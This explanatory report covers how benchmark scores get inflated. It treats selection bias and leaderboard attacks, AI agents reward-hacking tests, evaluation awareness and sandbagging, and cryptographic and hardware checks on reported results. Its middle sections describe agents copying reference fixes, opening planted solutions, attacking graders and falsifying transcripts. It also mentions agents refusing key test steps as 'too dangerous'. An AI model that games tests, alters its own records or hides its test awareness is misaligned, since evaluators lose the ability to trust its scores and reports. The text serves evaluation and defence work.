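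Choosing a model by its score is sensible because, if some variants really are better, the highest score will tend to belong to one of them. But it is a mistake to report the winning score as if it were a fresh measurement, because the selection biases it upward. The same bias arises when a tester tries ten prompts, ten random seeds or ten graders and keeps the most favourable result.

### How feedback wears out a held-out set

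The error from testing many variants on the same items is easy to limit if the developer fixes the list of variants before seeing any scores. With 1,000 variants and 4,000 items, a standard bound guarantees with 95% confidence that every score is within 3.6 points of its true value. The guarantee fails when developers use earlier scores to design the next variant, because the new variant then depends on the test items.

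Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how bad this can get on a competition leaderboard. The attacker knows nothing about the task, which is to predict hidden yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit many sets of random guesses.
2. Keep the sets that the leaderboard scores at 50% or better.
3. For each item, take the majority vote of the kept sets, and submit the result.

Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random submissions and 4,000 labels, a rough calculation puts the final submission's leaderboard score at 61%, although its accuracy on any other data is 50%. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack and found a strong bias of this kind, while the same submission did no better than chance on 8,000 labels the leaderboard had not used. A developer who in good faith keeps every change that raises the score and drops the rest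 is doing a milder version of this.

One defence is to release less information. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a procedure called Thresholdout, which stands between the developer and the held-out set:

1. The developer submits a model, and the procedure computes its score on both the training set and the held-out set.
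2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as one point, plus some random noise, the developer gets back only the training score.
3. If they differ by more, the developer gets the held-out score with noise added, and the procedure deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the procedure stops answering.

The noise keeps any single held-out item from having much influence on the answers, so the developer learns little about particular items. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of accurate answers can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of the submissions overfit. But the constants in the proof are so large that the theorem requires about 69 million held-out items to guarantee 1,000 answers within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10. The method may work with far fewer in practice, and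 Dwork and colleagues illustrate it on synthetic data, but the guarantee doesn't cover a benchmark of ordinary size.

Blum and Hardt's own defence, the Ladder, is simpler. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. In the version without a preset margin, the submission must improve by one standard error of the paired difference. Small lucky gains therefore give the attacker no feedback to use. Under an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows at least with √k, where k is the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. The Ladder's error bound grows with the cube root of log k, so the same increase in submissions raises it by only 26%.

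The Ladder is weaker when one participant opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed to guarantee a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Both defences also require somebody to keep the labels secret and control access to them, so they do not help with a public benchmark that developers can run themselves as often as they like.

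### How much overfitting occurs in practice

Overfitting in real competitions looks much milder than the attack would suggest. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a photo quality contest on Kaggle, a competition website, and found little overfitting. Scores on the 3,600 public test items were close to those on the 8,400 private ones, and the Ladder would have produced nearly the same rankings. Chance affected the rankings more than overuse did. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Blum and Hardt could statistically distinguish only two of the next nine submissions from the leader.

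Blum and Hardt offer the explanation that people who use the leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best in effect follow the Ladder's rule on their own.

In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new sets but largely kept their ranking. The lower scores could mean that developers had overfitted the old sets or that the new items were harder. Heavy overfitting should have hurt some models more than others and changed the ranking, so it is a less likely explanation for most of the drop. The stable ranking doesn't rule out a small overfitting effect shared by all models. The results also come from image classifiers at a time when developers had less money at stake in leaderboard positions.

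### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. A statistical model converts the wins and losses into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads a rival by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, and a model that leads by 11 points should win about 52%.

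*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many anonymous variants at once and published a score only for the model they released. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before launching Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The study found no private variants from academic laboratories.

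The size of the resulting bias is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the best-of-k formula, those figures imply that the spread between variants had a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

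Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This doesn't answer the complaint, because picking the best of several results turns ordinary noise into an upward bias. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy. With that error, the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high, at least until more votes arrived.

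Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. Some of that gap is probably real, which supports LMArena's argument that private testing helps companies find their best model.

New votes can reduce the selection bias. Under a policy that LMArena updated in September 2025, a model tested in private has a preliminary score until it has collected enough votes after its release. The bias would disappear if the final score included only those later votes, but would merely shrink if it also included earlier ones. For example, an excess of 22 points from 1,000 early votes would fall to about 7 after 2,000 new ones.

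New votes can't correct for tuning to the leaderboard's audience. Testing private variants lets a company collect more prompts and votes, which it can train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to public votes.

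LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit several variants, subject to capacity. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena is defending its own product. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address selective disclosure. The criticism of selective disclosure seems right even if the bias is only 11 points. The updated policy still allows private variants and gives their results only to the developer, so readers don't learn how many attempts preceded a published score.

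### Signs of selection and overuse

The most useful indicator is the number of variants and settings that the publisher tried on the reported items. With a rough estimate of the correlation between their scores, a reader can use this number to calculate the excess expected from picking the best result, and compare it with the claimed lead. A lead of 2 points means little if the winner was the best of 10 and the expected excess is 1.7. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to record every setting they tried and discarded, with reasons. A publisher can understate the number, and only complete logs would reveal the missing runs. On a public benchmark, the number also leaves out what developers learned from other teams' results.

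Preregistration means fixing the research plan before collecting data. In the Network's version, testers document, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they start work with the model. A reader can then check whether the published metric, items and number of runs match the plan. A deviation can have an innocent cause, since a tester may have had to repair a broken harness halfway through. Readers also can't tell from the plan whether testers did private runs before registering it.

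Testers can prevent much of the bias by tuning on one set of items and reporting results on another. The Network's guidance of July 2026 suggests using 70–80% of items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result (the evaluation set), plus an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items for trying things by hand and reading the model's responses. The three sets should not overlap, and testers should not look at the evaluation set until tuning is complete.

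Related items, such as questions about the same passage, should stay in one set. Otherwise the tester is partly tuning on the evaluation set.

Reserving items for evaluation makes the reported score less precise. With 500 items and 10 equally good variants whose errors have a correlation of 0.75, reporting the best result on all the items gives a typical error (root mean square) of about 2.6 points, including the bias. Reserving 125 items for evaluation removes the bias but doubles the standard error to 4.4 points, so the reported score will usually be further from the truth. However, the tester can then state a valid confidence interval that doesn't depend on how many variants were tried before. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more. For a benchmark this small, writing more items would be better than any split.

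A missing confidence interval is a warning sign, but a reported one proves little unless the publisher also states the calculation method. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on tests with partial credit, which tends to make intervals too wide. The report also ignored clusters of related questions in reading tests, which probably made those intervals too narrow. Anyone with the scores for individual questions can recompute the interval.

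The strongest check is to run the chosen model once on fresh items and report that score. This removes selection bias even when nobody knows how many variants the developer tried. It is less effective at detecting bias in the original score. With 500 old and 500 new items, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so if selection had inflated the old score by 3.4 points, the bias would often go undetected.

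## Systems that exploit or recognise their test

A model that only answers questions can affect its score only through its answers. An agent can also run programs, open files and sometimes use the internet, which gives it other ways to raise its score. If it shares a machine with its grader, it may find the reference solution there or alter the results that the grader reads. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task that the score should reflect.

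The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the accepted fixes from the projects' version history. Without those answers, its score would have been about 61%. Unlike accidental grader errors, loopholes like this can do more damage as models improve, because a more capable agent may find ones that earlier agents missed.

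### What a benchmark permits

In May 2026 Wang and colleagues introduced BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. From past incidents they derived eight classes of flaw:

- Isolation failure: the agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the grading.
- Answers shipped with the test: the agent can reach the reference solution, either on the machine or online.
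- Remote code execution: the grader runs or interprets material that the agent controls.
- Prompt injection: a submission contains text that a grading model treats as instructions.
- Weak string matching: the grader gives credit for expected words without checking the work.
- Gaps in the evaluation logic: the agent can meet the scoring conditions by an easier route than the task.
- Trust in untrusted output: the grader accepts a report, such as a list of test results, that the agent can influence.
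- Excessive permissions: the agent has access that the task doesn't require.

BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and where the grader handles material from the agent. It then searches for the eight classes. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official software. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in 10 popular agent benchmarks. On nine of them, its exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, which combines several kinds of task, where the score stayed below 90%. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a poor measure of the danger, because one flaw in the shared software can matter more than dozens of faulty tasks.

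A second coding agent patched each benchmark, and the patches stopped nearly all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on each of these four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were still highly vulnerable after the first round. Wang and colleagues blame designs that put the agent and the grader too close together, which patching the code can't fix.

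A result of zero means this attacker found nothing more. Claude Code did both the attacking and the patching in these experiments, so the two sides may have shared blind spots.

### What tested models did

BenchJack's scores show what an attacker can achieve after studying the benchmark's source code, which a tested agent usually hasn't done. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites another audit, which covered 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks. An attacker with only the task description could hack 16% of them. To find out what models did, Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 transcripts of passing runs from 29 combinations of model and benchmark. A transcript is the full record of a model's inputs, outputs and actions during one test item.

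A pass is unearned if it does not reflect the capability that the task tests, and the integrity gap is the share of passes that are unearned. An unearned pass is a violation only if the transcript shows a way of bypassing the test, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. In one unearned pass that was not a violation, an agent attributed facts to a web article although the text it had fetched did not contain them. The grader accepted the answer, but nothing showed that the agent was exploiting a weakness in the grading.

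Software first searched each transcript for signs such as access to version history or outside websites. A language model then gave a verdict, a second model challenged it, and a third settled any disagreement. Passes counted as legitimate unless a judge found evidence against them.

The table gives the results for SWE-bench Pro, where violations were most common.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Violation rate (95% interval) | Integrity gap |
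|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% (15–38%) | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% (60–84%) | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% (4–25%) | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 | 2% (1–7%) | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% (59–76%) | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% (0–4%) | 4% |

Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task, while the other models had one. A task counted as a violation if even one passing attempt involved a violation, so the extra attempts probably raised Opus 4.7's rate, and the increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may be larger than it looks. GPT-5.1 Codex had almost no violations, but nearly a third of its passes were unearned.

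Violations can also reverse a comparison between two models. Fable 5 passed 52 of the 70 sampled tasks, 39 of them with a violation, while Fable 5.1 passed 36, 4 of them with a violation. The reported score fell from 74% to 51%, even though the number of tasks passed without a violation rose from 13 to 32. Some of Fable 5's violations may have been on tasks it could have solved honestly, so the true improvement is uncertain.

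Luo and colleagues don't attribute the low violation rates of the two newest models to better alignment. Access to version history and the internet varied between test configurations, and most of the earlier violations used version history. Differences in which tasks the models passed explain only a little of the fall, since Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

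On the other four benchmarks, no model's violation rate exceeded 13%. These included Terminal-Bench, although BenchJack could hack almost all of Terminal-Bench's tasks.

The judges are less well tested than these percentages suggest. Two of the researchers labelled 39 transcripts by hand as legitimate passes, violations or other unearned passes, and agreed on 31. The automated verdicts matched all 31, which by the rule of three is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. That limit applies only to cases clear enough for two people to agree on.

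### Planted answers

Testers can do without a judge by planting something for the agent to find. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder containing the reference solution and the grading tests to each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. Monitoring software recorded whenever an agent opened either. They ran five models on every task under five sets of instructions. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

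| Model | No added instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid information leaks | Do not access solutions or tests | Do not read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

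General warnings reduced access for every model except Gemini, and specific prohibitions nearly eliminated it for most. But a tester can write a specific prohibition only for a known flaw. Roth and colleagues therefore regard the second column of rates, where the instruction is vague, as the most realistic.

The monitoring reliably detects access, but access is not always cheating. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the note's published wording only describes the files. An agent without further instructions could reasonably think it was allowed to read them. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The monitoring counts that run as a hack, just as it would if the agent had secretly copied the solution. The last two columns are better evidence of misconduct because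 the instructions there are explicit.

The figures are a lower bound on reward hacking in these runs, since an agent could have used another flaw that nobody was monitoring. They don't estimate how often agents cheat on the ordinary Terminal-Bench, which lacks the planted folder.

The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the kind of opportunity. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by satisfying tests that contradict the task description, and all four passed on 78–100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, none exceeded 2%. GLM-5.2 had the highest rate of the four with the planted folder but the lowest on ImpossibleBench. A single figure for a model's tendency to cheat would therefore be misleading.

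### How to count a cheated pass

Once testers have found cheating, they have to decide how it affects the score. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 50 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. There are three obvious rules:

- Counting cheated passes as failures gives 50/100, or 50%.
- Leaving them out gives 50/80, or 62.5%.
- Counting them as successes gives 70/100, or 70%.

If the testers caught every case, the agent's score without cheating would have been between 50% and 70%, depending on how many of the 20 tasks it could have solved honestly. Assuming that it would have done as well on those 20 as on the other 80 gives an estimate within that range. This estimate is probably too generous, because agents may cheat mostly where they are struggling. In the planted-answer experiment, they cheated more on harder tasks.

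The choice of rule changed the result far more in a real case from June 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

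| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheated attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that affect the estimate most, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not much more capable than competing models, so the highest figure is hard to believe.

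A publisher who reports only one of these scores makes an important choice for the reader. Reporting the score under all three rules takes almost no extra work once the attempts are labelled, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores shows how much the result depends on the labels. A small gap is reassuring only if cheating was detected reliably, because an undetected cheated pass counts as a success under every rule.

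### Agents that investigate the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

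The agents could already produce the secret strings that served as proof of success, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any string obtained by the wrong method. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that unintended faults in the benchmark made impossible. Broken items can therefore lower a score and may also push a persistent agent towards exploiting the grader.

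The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. A transcript is weaker evidence if the agent can alter it. METR acknowledges limits to its conclusions. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts.

Agents have much less opportunity to game a test when they are kept away from the scoring. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve on the best published results of scientific benchmarks. In a pilot with the original code and data, they found severe gaming in 5 of 12 tasks. For example, some agents reported results for only a favourable part of the test set or changed the scoring method.

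For the main study, Zhong and colleagues gave the agents only training and validation data. A separate agent ran the submitted work on the test set, and a third looked for misconduct but flagged no runs. Auditing agents from different developers then checked half the runs and also flagged none. All the auditors had caught every known case of cheating from the pilot, which makes the clean result more credible. But Zhong and colleagues had also repaired the benchmarks' data splits and scoring scripts, so separating the agents from the test set may not fully explain the result.

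### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It does no harm by itself, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make its score on a safety test too favourable. In the opposite problem, called sandbagging, a model deliberately fails tasks it could solve. It might do so if it inferred that a high score on a dangerous skill would lead its developer to restrict it.

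Both are hard to see in a transcript. A deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models wrote with what was going on inside them. They began with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The model's internal state after reading a prompt is a long list of numbers, a. Averaging the differences between the paired states gives a direction v, and the score of any new prompt is

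s = (a · v)/|v|

A low score means the internal state resembles the states produced by the evaluator prompts. Heidari and colleagues tested whether this score could separate real user conversations from benchmark questions. In every model, the score achieved an AUROC above 70% at the best layer (one of the model's successive processing steps), compared with 50% for guessing.

They then gave each model 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, collected three responses to each, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the responses showed awareness of being tested. For every model, at least 93.9% of responses showed no such awareness. The internal score poorly predicted which prompts would draw a comment about testing. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was weaker than the best result from random directions.

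The results of Heidari and colleagues suggest that a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence of its internal state. They don't prove that the silent models recognised the test, because benchmark questions differ from user conversations in subject and style, and the internal score may partly reflect those differences. The score does seem to have some connection with awareness, since the models commented on being tested more often when the researchers pushed the models' internal states towards the evaluator side.

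Detectors of evaluation awareness would be easier to test on models whose awareness was already known. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built for this purpose. It adds a marker with no obvious meaning to its response whenever it believes it is being evaluated, but never mentions the evaluation. A detector that works on this model could still fail on one whose tendency not to mention evaluations arose in ordinary training.

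The rate of stated evaluation awareness is useful mainly when it is high. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned being tested that the results would not be reliable. A low rate can mean either that a model doesn't recognise tests or that it recognises them without mentioning them. Training a model not to mention tests would lower the rate without necessarily changing whether it recognises them.

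METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR may become more worried if future models show far fewer signs of misconduct, since those models might have learned to avoid detection.

Testers can check for deliberate underperformance by looking for a large rise in score after a small change, such as a different prompt or brief further training. Such a rise suggests that the model already had the skill. The earlier low score may not have been deliberate, however, because a new prompt can fix a formatting fault in the harness.

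### Idle agents and transcript scanners

The easiest check of an agent benchmark is to run an agent that does nothing. It should score zero, or whatever chance would give. A higher score usually means that the grader accepts empty work, although in some benchmarks doing nothing is the correct response to certain tasks. The check misses flaws that an agent must act to exploit. In SWE-bench, each task includes tests that fail on the original code, so an idle agent should score 0%, yet BenchJack could hack nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified. Testers therefore also need the score of an agent that attacks the grader and ignores the tasks.

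The integrity gap, measured after a run, is the part of an agent's score that it did not earn legitimately. Calculating it for thousands of transcripts requires an automatic scanner, usually a language model. The scanner's own errors also need to be measured, using recall (the share of real exploits it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct).

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as scanners on 5,021 examples from six existing datasets. The best were right more than 93% of the time and flagged 2–4% of clean examples, while the weakest, GPT-5 Nano, flagged 35%. Transcripts of agents using tools over many steps matter most here, and on these the four strongest models tested on all the data had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other examples. The study also excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, so the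 results may not carry over to long runs.

Finding the exact actions in an exploit is harder still. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports a test with 169 transcripts, some containing exploits that the researchers inserted. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the offending commands on average, but only 55% of its flags were correct. A human reviewer can use such a scanner to decide where to look, but its flags are too unreliable to use as verdicts.

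Scanner errors also distort the integrity gap and can be corrected for in the same way as grader errors. Suppose a scanner flags 10% of passes and has a false alarm rate of 3%. If its recall is 90%, the corrected gap is (0.10 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or 8.0%. If its recall on agent transcripts is actually 65%, the corrected gap is 11.3%. Testers should measure recall on transcripts like the ones they are scanning. They should also measure false alarms separately for honest failures, as *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) does, because a clumsy but honest attempt can resemble a failed exploit.

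### Scanning before a run or reading transcripts after it

Wang and colleagues argue for scanning benchmarks for flaws before testing agents on them. Reading transcripts finds a flaw only after an agent has used it, costs money for every run, and depends on unreliable detectors. A scan can protect every later test of every model, and a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. But a scan can't show whether a flaw affected any particular score, and it doesn't help with evaluation awareness.

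Luo and colleagues start from the transcripts because these show which flaws models have exploited. That matters when maintainers have limited time and a long list of flaws, or when a developer has already published a score. For a new benchmark, scanning for flaws first seems the better use of effort, because a flaw that affects every task can ruin all the results, and fixing it before anyone runs the test avoids withdrawing scores later.

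After a repair, evaluators need both to replay the agent's recorded actions and to run the agent again. On one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked an agent's route to protected material in the version history. Replaying the agent's recorded actions no longer retrieved anything, so the repair appeared to work. In fresh runs, however, one attempt in seven found another readable copy of the withheld test elsewhere in the environment. After they removed that copy, no agent reached the protected material in the next set of runs.

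On another task, three models had found the same reference material in different online repositories, so blocking individual addresses would not have been enough. Luo and colleagues cut off all outside network access. The task became much harder, and only one of the three models solved it, once in three attempts. That success showed that the repaired task was still possible.

These repairs covered only three tasks, and a few clean attempts are weak evidence that a leak is gone. If one attempt in seven would find the leak, a tester needs 20 fresh attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

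## Records and proofs that the reported test was run

When a publisher reports that a model scored 90%, outsiders usually have only the publisher's word that the model was run on the stated test with the stated settings. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "verifiable testing" for evidence that a reported metric came from the declared test set, a fixed model and the specified procedure.

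### Reports, code and logs

A written report is the weakest evidence that the reported test was run, because a publisher can write down any number. Honest reports also omit details. The documentation for the cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited left half of the settings undefined.

Published code removes some doubt about whether the reported test was run, if the report identifies the exact version. Version-control software such as Git gives each saved state of the code an identifier computed from its contents. A label such as "latest" is less useful because people can move it to newer code. Similarly, a company can update a model without changing its name. But even an exact identifier doesn't prove that the publisher ran that version of the code.

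Logs record what happened during the run. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, give guidance from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and other organisations. By their account, anyone interpreting the logs of an agent's test needs to know:

- the task, including how the scoring works
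- the model's settings, such as temperature and token limit
- the agent's scaffold and its maximum number of steps
- the environment and the tools available in it
- the prompts and error messages that the agent saw

The logs can hold the model's responses and reasoning, its tool calls and their results, timestamps, token counts and error codes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds to this list the grader's input, scoring criteria and decision, which an outsider needs in order to check the grading.

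Such logs can change how a score should be interpreted. Dubois and colleagues describe a cybersecurity test on which models did unexpectedly badly. The transcripts showed that some agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous", so the low score partly reflected unwillingness rather than lack of skill. They also mention AgentHarm, a safety benchmark whose error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". This revealed to the models that they were being evaluated, and researchers discovered the problem only later.

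In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues filter out incomplete runs, which suits their purpose of studying how agents behave. A log that supports a published score should keep those runs, because a publisher could otherwise remove failures by calling them incomplete. Outsiders can also check for missing runs by counting transcripts. The example has 1,247 transcripts from four models, a total that isn't divisible by four, so the models can't all have contributed the same number. The filter may explain this, and it hardly matters in a tutorial, but a publisher should explain every run missing from the log behind a published score.

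Logs are also easy to edit. METR found agents falsifying parts of their own transcripts, so the harness should write logs somewhere the agent can't access. The publisher can still edit them afterwards.

### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different string, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A publisher can therefore fix a test plan in advance without revealing it:

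1. Write a file d with the hashes of the model's weights, the test items and the code, plus all the settings.
2. Choose a long random number r and compute the hash c = H(r, d).
3. Publish c in a public log that somebody else runs, so that its date is reliable.
4. Run the test.
5. Publish r and d. Anyone can recompute c and see that the plan has not changed.

The random number prevents guessing. Without it, an outsider could hash all 1,001 possible scores from 0.0% to 100.0% and find the one that matches the publisher's commitment.

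The same method works for logs. A publisher with 1,000 transcripts can hash each one, hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single hash remains. The result is called a Merkle tree. The publisher can later show that a transcript was in the set by revealing it along with about ten hashes from the tree. The owner of a sealed test could use this to show an auditor a random sample of transcripts while keeping the rest secret.

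*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a blind commit-and-reveal protocol on a blockchain for outsiders who check published scores. In its pilot study, the language models used as graders changed their scores on some tasks once the blinding was lifted.

A commitment shows that a file hasn't changed since the commitment was published, but the file may have been false from the start. A publisher could also commit to ten plans and open only the one that gave the best result. Readers should therefore ask for an explanation of every unopened commitment.

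### Repeating the test and identifying the model

Invented results are hard to sustain if an outside party can repeat the test. The repeated score will rarely match the reported score exactly. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two honest runs on the same 500 questions could easily differ by 5 points, so a 4-point gap is not a sign of fraud.

An outsider often has to use the developer's online service, which may not run the model that the publisher tested. A provider might save money by serving a smaller model or a quantised version of the original. Several statistical tests are designed to detect such substitutions from the service's responses.

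*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats it as a comparison of two samples. The auditor collects responses x from the service and responses y from a trusted copy of the model, then computes

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here k measures how similar two responses are, for example by the share of positions where their characters match. If both samples come from the same model, responses are as similar across the samples as within them, so D is close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the responses between the two samples and recomputes D.

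*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one response per prompt from the service. The auditor generates many responses to the same prompt with the trusted copy and ranks the service's response among them by score. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. The prompts can look like ordinary traffic, which makes it harder for a provider to spot the audit and switch to the right model. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses no generated comparison responses and scores the service's responses directly under the claimed model.

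These tests can miss simple forms of cheating. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that model equality testing detected quantised versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually little more often than its false alarm rate of 5%. For larger models, the test did no better than chance when the provider used a substitute for only 20% of responses. Different serving software could also produce false results even when the provider used the right model.

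All of these tests need a trustworthy reference. Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, but an evaluator who saved enough responses during the original test could compare them with later ones.

### Secure hardware

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The chip hashes the software that starts inside it and signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves for tests in which the developer won't reveal the weights and the auditor won't reveal the items:

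1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs the key together with the hashes of the software.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hashes with the published image.
3. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and items. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
4. The test code runs on the model and produces a single overall result.
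5. The chip signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the code and the items. The statement goes into a public log.

Users can later talk to the model in another enclave, which shuts down if the hash of the loaded weights differs from the logged hash. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves could not use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs such models. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 21.7, which is the ratio for the ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five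 times with GPUs that support enclaves.

The model also had to be quantised because of memory limits. The quantised model scored 51.4% on MMLU in the enclave, against 58.9% for the unquantised model on a GPU, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in. An enclave can certify that a developer made the quantised model from the unquantised one, but not that the two perform alike, so the attested score applies only to the quantised model.

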